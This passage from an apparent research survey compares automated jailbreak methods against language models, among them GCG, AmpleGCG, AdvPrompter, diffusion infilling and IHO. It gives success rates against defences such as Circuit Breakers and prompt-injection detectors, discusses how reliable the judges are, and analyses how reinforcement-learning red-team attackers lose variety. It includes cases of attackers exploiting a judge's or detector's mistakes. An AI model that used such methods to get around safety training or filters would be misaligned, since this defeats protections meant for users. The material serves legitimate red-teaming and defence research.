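| AdvPrompter | Suffixes from a search that it guides | Token probabilities |
| Diffusion infilling | Ordinary text | None |
| IHO | Pairs of better and worse prompts | Replies |

### Early comparisons with GCG

Liao and Sun tested AmpleGCG on 100 requests that it had not seen in training. The target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same model that AmpleGCG's training suffixes had successfully attacked.

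| Attack | Suffixes tried per request | Success, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1 |
| The same searches, keeping every suffix | 192,000 | 16 |
| GCG, one suffix for all requests | 1 | 39 |
| The same universal search, keeping the best suffix at each step | 257 | 94 |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83 |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99 |

The test was biased against searching separately for each request, because Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests from those on which such searches had already failed. On 30 randomly chosen requests, the final GCG suffix succeeded for 20 percent, and at least one suffix from the whole search succeeded for 77 percent.

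The list of universal suffixes came closest to AmpleGCG's success rate. With 257 tries each, AmpleGCG succeeded on 99 percent of requests and the fixed list on 94 percent, so adapting the suffix to the request added only five points. AmpleGCG took six minutes to write 200 suffixes for each of the 100 requests, while searching separately for each request took 122 hours.

AdvPrompter's results fit the common claim that generators are weaker than search on each prompt. Paulus and colleagues ran a separate GCG search on each training request and compared the single result of each search with one or ten suffixes from AdvPrompter. The table gives success rates in percent.

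| Target | GCG, one try | AdvPrompter, one try | AdvPrompter, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.1 | 56.7 | 93.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 95.4 | 48.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 69.6 | 97.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 100.0 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 100.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

GCG was stronger on every target with one try each, but AdvPrompter nearly caught up on most of them with ten. AdvPrompter did much better on Llama-2 when it was first trained on suffixes made against Vicuna-13B, reaching 23.4 percent with one try and 48.4 percent with ten. These rates come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. A stricter judge lowered success rates by 10 to 15 percent but did not change the methods' ranking.

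On held-out requests, Paulus and colleagues compared AdvPrompter only with universal suffixes, although an attacker could run a new GCG search on any request. With one try against Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter succeeded 33.4 percent of the time and the universal GCG suffixes succeeded 36.7 percent of the time. With ten tries, AdvPrompter's success rate was 87.5 percent and the suffixes' was 82.7 percent.

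AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while a GCG search takes about 20 minutes. Training AdvPrompter took about 16 hours, roughly as long as 50 searches run one after another. SPARK, the image generator, needed about 231,000 images to make up for its training. A trained text attacker can do so after far fewer uses because searching over text takes so long.

Later training methods made this kind of attacker much stronger. *ProAdvPrompter* reports success rates of 99.68 percent on Llama-2-7B and 97.12 percent on Llama-3-8B with ten tries. It adds a prompt template and repeatedly fine-tunes the attacker on its own best suffixes. AdvPrompter's low score on Llama-2 was therefore due more to its training than to a limit on what one network can store.

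### Results on defended models

Diffusion infilling outperformed GCG by a wider margin on models with extra training to resist attacks. Lüdke and colleagues tested infilling on six chatbots, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and 2,000 prompts per request. On the three undefended models, infilling succeeded on every request, while GCG succeeded on 70 to 97 percent. On the three defended models, infilling succeeded on 88 to 100 percent and GCG on 1 to 20 percent.

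The results on undefended models mostly show what an attack can achieve with many tries. Best-of-N, which randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals in the original request, also succeeded on every request on those models. Many tries alone weren't enough on two of the defended models, where Best-of-N succeeded on only 6 and 2 percent of requests.

The IHO study used a more even test. It trained IHO on 60 JailbreakBench requests, held out the other 40, and scored 512 replies per request for each attack in the table below. An attack succeeded on a request only if StrongREJECT, a language model that judges harmfulness, scored at least one reply above 0.8. The table shows the share of held-out requests on which each attack succeeded. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The last four targets are defended.

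| Target | GCG | AmpleGCG | Jailbreak-R1 | Infilling | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
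| Circuit Breakers with a detector | not applicable | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Circuit Breakers is a training method that makes a model tend to produce empty or incoherent text in response to harmful requests. Against a model trained this way, IHO succeeded on 29 of the 40 held-out requests and GCG on none. Against undefended Qwen-7B, IHO succeeded on only six more held-out requests than GCG, and on one more of the 60 training requests, where IHO scored 0.87 and GCG 0.85.

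IHO and GCG had equal numbers of scored replies, but these counts leave out much of the work each method did. IHO collected up to about 92,000 replies from each target during training. GCG used the target's gradients and ran a 500-step search for every request, testing many candidates at each step. GCG's 512 scored replies came from roughly the last ten steps, with 50 replies per step. Each step changes one token, so those replies tested only a few very similar prompts, while IHO wrote a new prompt for every try. Liao and Sun found many successful suffixes earlier in GCG's searches, so GCG might have scored higher if its 512 replies had covered the whole search.

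Some of AmpleGCG's shortfall on Qwen-7B, where it scored 0.25, must come from moving the attack to a different model, so the score does not measure its amortization gap. Liao and Sun trained one version on suffixes for Llama-2 and another on suffixes for Vicuna and Guanaco models, but none on suffixes for Qwen. The IHO study used the default settings from a software toolbox that Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) present in *AdversariaLLM*, where they describe its AmpleGCG attack as transfer-based. Measuring the gap would require an AmpleGCG trained against Qwen and a much better estimate of the best possible attack.

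The IHO paper's "adapting" results on the 60 training requests come from one network per target, trained on all the requests together to save computation, although the name might suggest that an attack was optimized for each request. The comparison therefore shows how well a shared attacker works on familiar and new requests, but not how well IHO would do if trained separately on each request.

This shared attacker generalized well to new requests. Averaged over the eight targets in the study, it succeeded on 64 percent of training requests and 70 percent of held-out ones. The held-out requests were probably a little easier, since other methods also tended to score higher on them.

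### How far to trust the judges

The results depend heavily on what counts as a success. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, both GCG and IHO succeeded on every held-out request against Qwen-7B, so IHO's advantage there is in how harmful the replies are. On Circuit Breakers, the lower threshold raised IHO's success rate from 0.72 to 1.00 but GCG's only from 0.00 to 0.03, so GCG rarely gets even a mildly harmful reply.

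IHO trains on scores from StrongREJECT, so it may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. The researchers checked for this by scoring the held-out replies with HarmBench's judge, a different language model.

| Target | Infilling, StrongREJECT | IHO, StrongREJECT | Infilling, HarmBench | IHO, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
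| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

On Circuit Breakers, IHO's lead over infilling fell from 47 points under StrongREJECT to 10 under HarmBench's judge. Some of the original lead may come from IHO learning what StrongREJECT rewards. HarmBench's judge also gives scores close to 0 or 1, so it can miss differences between mildly and severely harmful replies. On the other two defended models, IHO led infilling by at least 20 points under both judges.

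A human check found many false positives among replies with StrongREJECT scores above 0.8. One author labelled up to 100 of these replies for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which attack or target had produced each one. The researchers then corrected the success rate using the share labelled harmful, $\hat p$, by counting a request with $K$ high-scoring replies as $1-(1-\hat p)^K$ of a success.

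Infilling on Circuit Breakers produced only 65 high-scoring replies, so the author labelled them all. After correction, the success rate fell from 0.367 to 0.117. The judge had overstated it by 213 percent, the largest overstatement in the study. IHO's success rates also fell after correction but stayed clearly above infilling's.

The human check didn't include GCG, so the exact size of IHO's lead over GCG is uncertain. However, GCG scored zero on Circuit Breakers, so false positives can't have hidden a GCG success there.

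### When attacks move to another target

IHO transfers best between models that are about equally hard to attack. It did poorly against stronger defences when trained on a weakly defended model, and training on a strongly defended model made it less effective against weak defences. The attacker seems to adapt to the level of resistance it faces in training.

An attacker can do better when trained on a different model from the one it will attack. The researchers attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an undisclosed content filter, with 128 tries per request. An IHO attacker trained on Qwen-32B succeeded on 92.5 percent of requests, compared with 85.0 percent for one trained on GLM itself. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5 percent and infilling on 27.5 percent. The researchers suspect that training on Qwen worked better because Qwen gave harmful replies more often early on,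 so the attacker had more successes to learn from. If training on the real target is this inefficient, the attacker trained on GLM may have fallen far short of its best possible success rate, and more training could narrow the gap.

Diffusion infilling doesn't train on any target model, so all its results are transfer results. Lüdke and colleagues sent 100 of its prompts per request to ChatGPT-5 and succeeded on 53 percent of requests. Best-of-N succeeded on 13 percent, and GCG suffixes made on a Llama model succeeded on 4 percent. The GCG suffixes transferred poorly, but this test doesn't measure how well GCG would do with access to ChatGPT-5's weights.

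### Attacks adapted to each defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 defences by attacking each with a strong attack suited to it. Some of the defences protect against harmful requests from users, and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

One study used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack searches over tokens. The reinforcement-learning attack has a language model suggest prompts and updates the model's weights based on the prompts' scores. The search attack is a genetic algorithm that keeps promising prompts and has a language model rewrite them. For the fourth, more than 500 people in an online competition tried to break defences by hand.

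| Defence | Type | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Optimized protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against known attacks | Search | 96% |
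| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasis on trusted instructions | Search | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Readers can't rank the attacks from the table, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and used different tests for different defences. The only direct comparison between gradients and reinforcement learning was on RPO, where the two were almost equal. On a selected subset of cases, the search attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people working on the same problems made far more varied attempts than a single attacker would.

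Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable for language models and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Their genetic search optimizes prompts for each case, as GCG does, but uses a language model to propose the changes. Its strength matters for the comparison with trained generators because it shows that search on each prompt can be effective on text even against defences that make GCG look weak.

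Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack changes a model's weights. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and allowed large amounts of computation. They didn't test whether a single trained attacker could handle new requests with little computation, so their success doesn't show that the attacker could be reused.

### Why trained attackers often beat GCG

GCG worked about as well with the predicted gradients of Ciosek and colleagues as with exact ones, so it is probably weak partly because gradients guide it poorly. Paulus and colleagues found similar evidence with AdvPrompter, whose search uses no gradients. Early in training, its suffixes were worse than those from AutoDAN, a search for readable prompts that does use gradients. Later suffixes were as good or better, although AdvPrompter's search tested far fewer candidate tokens. Gradients may matter less in a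 search for readable prompts because the readability requirement already rules out most tokens.

GCG can still do very well against weak targets, so poor guidance can't explain all its failures. It succeeded on 82 percent of held-out requests against Qwen-7B, and Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack reached 96 percent against RPO.

Software errors have also made GCG look weaker than it is. Some implementations allow sequences of tokens that no typed text would produce, so the search can find attacks that nobody could use. Beyer and colleagues fixed this and related errors, which raised GCG's success rate by up to 28 percent. The IHO study used their corrected software, so these errors probably don't explain its results.

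A more serious problem is that GCG optimizes the wrong thing. It tries to make the target begin with a particular agreeable phrase, and its loss can be low even when the first word is very unlikely. Suppose the phrase has ten tokens. With suffix A, the target gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.99. With suffix B, it gives every token a probability of 0.6. The losses are

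$$-\ln 0.01 - 9\ln 0.99 \approx 4.70 \quad \text{and} \quad -10\ln 0.6 \approx 5.11.$$

GCG selects A because its loss is lower. But if the target always writes its most likely token, it will almost certainly start with something else after A, perhaps a refusal, whereas it will write the whole phrase after B. Liao and Sun saw this pattern when low-loss suffixes failed. AdvPrompter reduces the problem by dividing the loss on the $t$-th token by $t$, so early tokens count more. The weighted losses here are 4.62 for A and 1.50 for B, so AdvPrompter would select B.

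A target model may begin by agreeing and still not give a harmful answer. IHO trains on the judge's score for the whole reply, which probably helps explain why it drew more harmful replies from Qwen-7B than GCG did. On the same model, GCG's judge scores stopped improving early, while IHO's kept rising.

Judge scores are an imperfect training goal too. When the researchers used IHO's training method on PAIR, an attacker based on an ordinary chatbot, its attacks succeeded more often against every target except Circuit Breakers. Against that target, the average judge score on held-out requests rose from 0.014 to 0.046, but fewer replies passed the 0.8 threshold for success. The researchers suspect that the attacker learned to ask milder questions that more often got slightly harmful answers.

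GCG's objective also can't fully explain its failure on Circuit Breakers. Diffusion infilling, like GCG, works from a desired reply and uses no harmfulness score, yet it succeeded on 25 percent of the held-out requests, while GCG succeeded on none. Something about the prompts must also matter.

A detector that replaces a harmful reply with a fixed refusal blocks the gradient GCG needs, so the IHO researchers did not test GCG against such defences. Their other defended models still provide gradients, which might be uninformative, but none of these studies measured that directly. The defences may simply have learned to resist familiar attacks, and GCG is one of the best known. Nasr and colleagues found that training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones, which fits this explanation.

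Language skill from pretraining seems to be an advantage. Diffusion infilling beat GCG on every defended model without any training on attacks. Lüdke and colleagues also compared three diffusion models and found that those pretrained on more text were stronger against the hardest targets. The best was pretrained on about 9 times as much text as the second and 34 times as much as the third. The models differed in other ways too, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference. Models later fine-tuned to answer questions were poor attackers, apparently because that training damaged their ability to infer a prompt from a reply.

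AmpleGCG shows that starting with a pretrained language model isn't enough. It failed on every defended model in the IHO study. It had learned to write GCG's nonsense suffixes, for which knowledge of ordinary language is little help. The attack also had to transfer to the defended models, which may also have contributed to the failure.

Learning from many requests is another advantage. The clearest evidence comes from the 56 requests on which Liao and Sun's separate GCG searches had failed. AmpleGCG succeeded on 96 percent of them with 100 suffixes each. Universal suffixes optimized by GCG on 25 other requests succeeded on 80 percent with 257 tries. A search on one hard request can get stuck, but attacks found on easier requests can also work on the hard one. A fixed list of suffixes provided most of this benefit without a generator.

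IHO's training also depends on applying what the attacker learns from one request to others. A request adds no training pairs until one of its prompts scores at least 0.35, so until then the attacker can improve on it only by learning from other requests. On Circuit Breakers, training raised success on held-out requests from 0.25 with infilling to 0.72, though the gain was much smaller under HarmBench's judge. The attacker had never trained on those requests, so what it learned must have applied to more than one request. Comparing IHO with versions trained separately on single requests, using the same total number of replies, would show how much the sharing contributes.

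Trained attackers have outperformed GCG, but this doesn't establish a general advantage over search on each prompt, because GCG is far from the strongest possible search of this kind. In March 2026, researchers reported that an AI agent had discovered much stronger search algorithms of this kind. The comparisons with AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter, diffusion infilling and IHO didn't include those algorithms, so trained attackers may not outperform the best search now available.

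## Why reinforcement learning narrows an attacker, and how variety is restored

Reinforcement learning makes a language model much better at attacking, but an attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on a few patterns that work. This narrowing comes partly from the training objective and partly from one network learning from its own samples. Researchers have kept more variety by rewarding new attacks, assigning the attacker many separate goals, and changing the distribution it is trained to match.

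### What reward and a KL penalty favour

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ the same probability for the model it started from, and $R(y)$ the prompt's average reward. Training for reward alone would put all the probability on the best prompts. Researchers usually counteract this with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The attacker then maximizes

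$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y) - b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number $b$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best distribution, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

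$$J(\pi) = b\log Z - b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right].$$

The first term is constant. The expectation in the second term is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best distribution is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting probability times $e^{R/b}$, normalized.

Training to this optimum multiplies the ratio of any two prompts' probabilities by $e^{(R_1 - R_2)/b}$. Prompts with equal rewards keep their starting proportions, but when $b$ is small, a slight difference in reward changes this ratio greatly.

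Suppose an attacker starts with three families of attack. Family A has a starting probability of 0.90 and never works, B has 0.09 and earns a reward of 0.8, and C has 0.01 and earns 1. The last column below gives the effective number of families, which is 3 when all the shares are equal and 1 when one family has everything. (It is $e$ raised to the entropy of the shares.)

| Penalty | A | B | C | Average reward | Effective families |
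|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| $b = 1$ | 79.8% | 17.8% | 2.4% | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| $b = 0.1$ | 0.2% | 54.8% | 45.0% | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| $b = 0.02$ | about 0 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Weakening the penalty at first makes the attacker stronger and more varied, because it moves probability away from a common family that never works. Weakening it further, from 0.1 to 0.02, adds only 0.11 to the average reward but eliminates one of the two useful families. If the tester gave B and C the same reward of 1, they would keep their starting ratio of nine to one no matter how weak the penalty became.

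### The first clear case

Perez and colleagues saw this narrowing in 2022. Their question-writing model had succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without training. They fine-tuned it on its own successes and then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving the KL penalty a weight of $\alpha$ and the reward a weight of $1-\alpha$. At the lowest KL weight they tried, $\alpha = 0.3$, the success rate rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Half a million questions at that rate would yield at least 200,000 failures, about eleven times as many as the untrained model found, but most would probably expose the same weakness.

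The penalty doesn't look especially weak. In the notation above, $b$ is roughly $0.3/0.7$, or 0.43. But the reward was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, and it keeps rising steeply as $p$ approaches 1. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the reward, which multiplies a question's relative probability by about 215. The objective therefore gave much more weight to some successful questions than to others that a developer would have found just as useful.

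With $\alpha = 0.4$, the trained model's questions were about as effective and varied as those written by paid human adversaries. Less training or a stronger penalty can thus keep an attacker's output varied enough to be useful.

### Narrowing in recent attackers

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, so they trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on some goals and held others out. On familiar goals, the best version succeeded 85 percent of the time, up from 33.89 percent before training. On new goals, it succeeded 29.35 percent of the time, up from 20.87 percent. Different judges scored the familiar and new goals, so the drop from 85 to 29.35 percent doesn't measure only how well the skill carried over.

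On average, the trained attackers' successful prompts were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Much of the variety came from another language model, which supplied up to 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request for each goal. Each instruction to the attacker combined one example with one disguise. When Padmakumar and colleagues instead trained an attacker on a single goal and rewarded it using a simple detector program, it wrote less complex attacks and more often exploited the detector's mistakes.

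Two studies from November 2026 track how attackers lose variety during training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker on 96 harmful requests in each of three runs. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts per request, and a judge marked each as a success or a failure. Training then made the successful prompts more likely and the failures less likely. After every second attacker update, the target model also trained on the successful attacks.

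Tava measured variety by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The spread is the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same request, as a fraction of that average before training. After 24 updates, the three runs had spreads of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The first prompt for each request, which had almost never worked before training, now worked for 58 to 85 percent of requests.

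In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell. The spread reached 1.41 in one and 1.66 in the other, and in one of them it stayed above 1 for eight updates. Variety also rises and then falls in the three-family example, though Tava's evidence doesn't show that the mechanism was the same. Prompts that presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment later came to dominate, rising from 14 percent of successes in the first three updates to 63 percent in the last three.

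### Why a small advantage takes over

A target that keeps learning may narrow the attacker by closing off one approach after another until few remain. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by keeping the target fixed in one run. In another run, Tava halved the attacker's learning rate.

| Run | Spread after 12 updates | Spread after 24 updates | Success per prompt after 24 updates |
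|---|---|---|---|
| Target also trains | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Target stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Target also trains, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the fixed target, so narrowing doesn't require a changing target. The difference in timing is less certain because each setup had only one run. The first two runs used identical settings for the first two updates, yet their spreads already differed by 0.16.

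From the first update onward, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set. A new prompt was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded. Towards the end of the run with a changing target, 83 to 88 percent of prompts had the same four-word opening, though it succeeded only moderately more often than the alternatives (62 percent compared with 52).

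Comparison with the KL-penalized optimum helps explain how a ten-point advantage could produce such dominance. Tava's reward was 0 or 1, and the optimum keeps prompts with equal rewards in their starting proportions. With a weak penalty, an ideal attacker would therefore drop its failures and keep its successes in their original proportions. If one opening worked 62 percent of the time and the others 52 percent, its share relative to theirs would grow by a factor of only $62/52$, or about 1.2.

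Now suppose the attacker can recognize the opening but can't tell which prompts with that opening will work. It has to treat every such prompt as earning the average reward of 0.62, and every other prompt as earning 0.52. The optimum multiplies the ratio between the two groups by $e^{0.10/b}$. With $b = 0.005$, the penalty weight in Tava's training loss, this factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

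Real training falls between these extremes, but records from the three earlier runs suggest that it went well beyond dropping failures. In the first three updates, prompts using fiction or hypotheticals made up 7 to 8 percent of all prompts and 10 to 18 percent of the successful ones. An attacker that only dropped its failures would have ended up using them about 10 to 18 percent of the time. In the last three updates, they made up 41 to 74 percent of all prompts. Some of that growth may reflect changes in the target, which was also learning during those runs.

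Sampling adds to the problem, because training can only reinforce attacks that the attacker happens to write. If it uses a certain kind of attack 1 percent of the time, about 85 percent of groups of 16 prompts will contain no attacks of that kind. A common approach with a modest advantage gets reinforced in nearly every update, while a better but rare one may disappear before the attacker learns to use it. The early image generators had a similar problem, where every batch pushed the shared pattern in the same direction.

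Tava also ruled out some technical causes. Training used at most 512 prompts per update, but these were as varied as the full set. Very large updates couldn't be the main cause either, since the run with the halved learning rate narrowed too. Tava concludes that changing the target or the learning rate mostly changes when narrowing happens, and that preventing it probably requires a different reward, which the experiments didn't test.

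### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for writing something new. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, a method from 2024, adds bonuses for prompts that differ from the attacker's earlier ones in wording and in meaning. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify a flaw in the bonus for meaning, which depends on a new prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts.

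Suppose the history holds 1,000 prompts and the attacker finds an unusual one whose similarity to each of them is 0.2. Once the history also holds ten copies of that prompt, its average similarity to the history is still only 0.208, so an eleventh copy gets almost the same bonus as the first. Zhao and colleagues compare each new prompt only with its nearest neighbours in the history. With ten neighbours, the eleventh copy has a similarity of 1 and gets no bonus.

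They also stop rewarding the attacker for making successful attacks more extreme. A harmfulness score of 0.96 is hardly more useful to a tester than one of 0.83, and the scoring model is imperfect anyway. DiveR-CT therefore sets a threshold for the average score:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{novelty}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{harmfulness score}] \ge d.$$

The full objective also keeps a KL penalty and a readability requirement. If the average score drops below $d$, training automatically puts more weight on harmfulness. Once the average reaches $d$, training can focus on novelty. This addresses the cause of the final collapse in the three-family example, where a small difference in reward eliminated one of two working families. Zhao and colleagues report more variety than curiosity-driven red-teaming across a range of success rates.

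Novelty rewards can also destabilize training. Padmakumar and colleagues tried a bonus for prompts that differed from a fixed set the untrained model had written. In one run, success fell slightly on familiar goals and rose on new ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. When they added the same bonus to their best setup, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. They had weighted the two rewards equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights.

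### Separating goals from attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split attack generation into two steps. An ordinary language model first produces thousands of goals, each with an example attack and a yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker then trains to achieve whichever goal it receives, so it can no longer earn full reward on every goal by succeeding at only one kind of harm.

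Different goals don't guarantee different tactics, since an attacker can fit every request into the same template. Beutel and colleagues therefore let the attacker make several attempts at each goal and reward each new attempt for differing from the previous ones. To make this reward depend on style rather than topic, they find the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and remove those directions from each attempt's embedding. The remainder mostly reflects how the attacker makes the request.

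They multiply the rewards instead of adding them, so an attack that works but repeats an earlier one earns very little rather than most of the reward.

The table gives results against GPT-4 Turbo on harmful requests, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Higher values in the middle columns mean more variety.

| Attacker | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
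| Prompted, no attack training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Separate goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The method restored much of the lost variety but moderately reduced the success rate. Results varied a lot between runs, especially with the curiosity reward, where the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.42.

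The separate goals contributed less to the gain than the design would suggest. Half of the success reward came from a general harmfulness classifier, and the attackers learned to satisfy the classifier while mostly ignoring their assigned goals. The attacker trained with one attempt achieved its assigned goal 15 percent of the time, and the two trained with several attempts did so only 3 percent of the time.

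The approach worked better for prompt injection, where the goal-specific question was the only measure of success, so the attacker couldn't earn reward by ignoring the goal. The trained attackers succeeded 32 to 42 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for prompting alone, and overall variety fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20–0.21.

### GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, trains to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward instead of searching for the highest reward. If $\tilde R(y)$ is the reward, the aim is

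$$\pi(y) = \frac{\tilde R(y)}{\sum_{y'} \tilde R(y')}.$$

In the earlier example, if the three families contained the same number of prompts, rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 would give them shares of 0, 44 and 56 percent, so both working families would remain.

A GFlowNet can have exactly the same aim as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the designer sets $\tilde R(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/b}$, the GFlowNet's target is the optimum $\pi^*$ from the start of this section. An earlier GFlowNet attacker used a target of this kind, the starting model's probability multiplied by a power of the harmfulness score.

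Even the updates can match. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, train on pairs of prompts with the loss

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{\tilde R(y_1)}{\tilde R(y_2)}\right]^2.$$

It is zero when the attacker's probabilities for the two prompts have the same ratio as their rewards. They show that when the attacker has just sampled both prompts itself, the average gradient is proportional to

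$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big(\log\pi(y) - \log\tilde R(y) - c\big)\big],$$

where $c$ is the average of the difference between the two logarithms. Substituting $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/b}$ for $\tilde R(y)$ turns this into the gradient of the KL-penalized objective $J$, apart from a constant factor and the sign, which differs because one procedure minimizes and the other maximizes. With the same target and fresh samples, then, a GFlowNet and KL-penalized reinforcement learning move the attacker in the same direction on average.

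Any advantage must come from elsewhere, possibly from exploration. The pairwise loss also works on prompts that the current attacker didn't write. Kwon and colleagues take 4 of the 12 prompts in each batch from a store of earlier attacks, which accepts only prompts that score well and differ from those already in it. A rare success therefore keeps contributing to training even if the attacker has almost stopped producing it.

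The other candidate is the target distribution. Multiplying a prompt's score by its probability under the starting model keeps the attacker close to prompts that this model already favours. Without that factor, the attacker learns to write gibberish, which the harmfulness classifier often gives a moderate score. Kwon and colleagues replaced the factor with a cutoff, under which a prompt receives its full score if its seven least likely tokens are plausible enough on average, and nothing otherwise. They counted the distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts, treating close variants as one.

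| Target distribution | Earlier GFlowNet loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score times starting probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score with a cutoff on the whole prompt's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Score with a cutoff on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Switching to the new cutoff while keeping the earlier loss raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring pairs with nearly equal scores, which are mostly noise, raised it to 121. The new cutoff therefore accounted for a large part of the improvement. The pairwise form matters less, since two simpler losses, based on a batch's average or median, did about as well, with 106 and 110.

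Zhao and colleagues object that GFlowNet training doesn't reward an attacker for looking for kinds of attack it has never seen, so the attacker depends on the examples it starts with. Both GFlowNet attackers here begin by training on existing collections of harmful prompts. The second comes from a smaller study, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026). Its success rate rose from 8 to 79 percent after GFlowNet training and a final round of imitating the best attacks. The average similarity between its prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so the attacks also became more varied, though the results don't separate the effects of the two stages.

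### Measures of variety disagree

Kwon and colleagues compared several attackers against a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows averages over three trials of 1,024 prompts. Word overlap is Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a prompt shares with the others. Lower values mean more variety. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks | Average embedding distance | Word overlap |
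|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | not reported | not reported |
| PPO with curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

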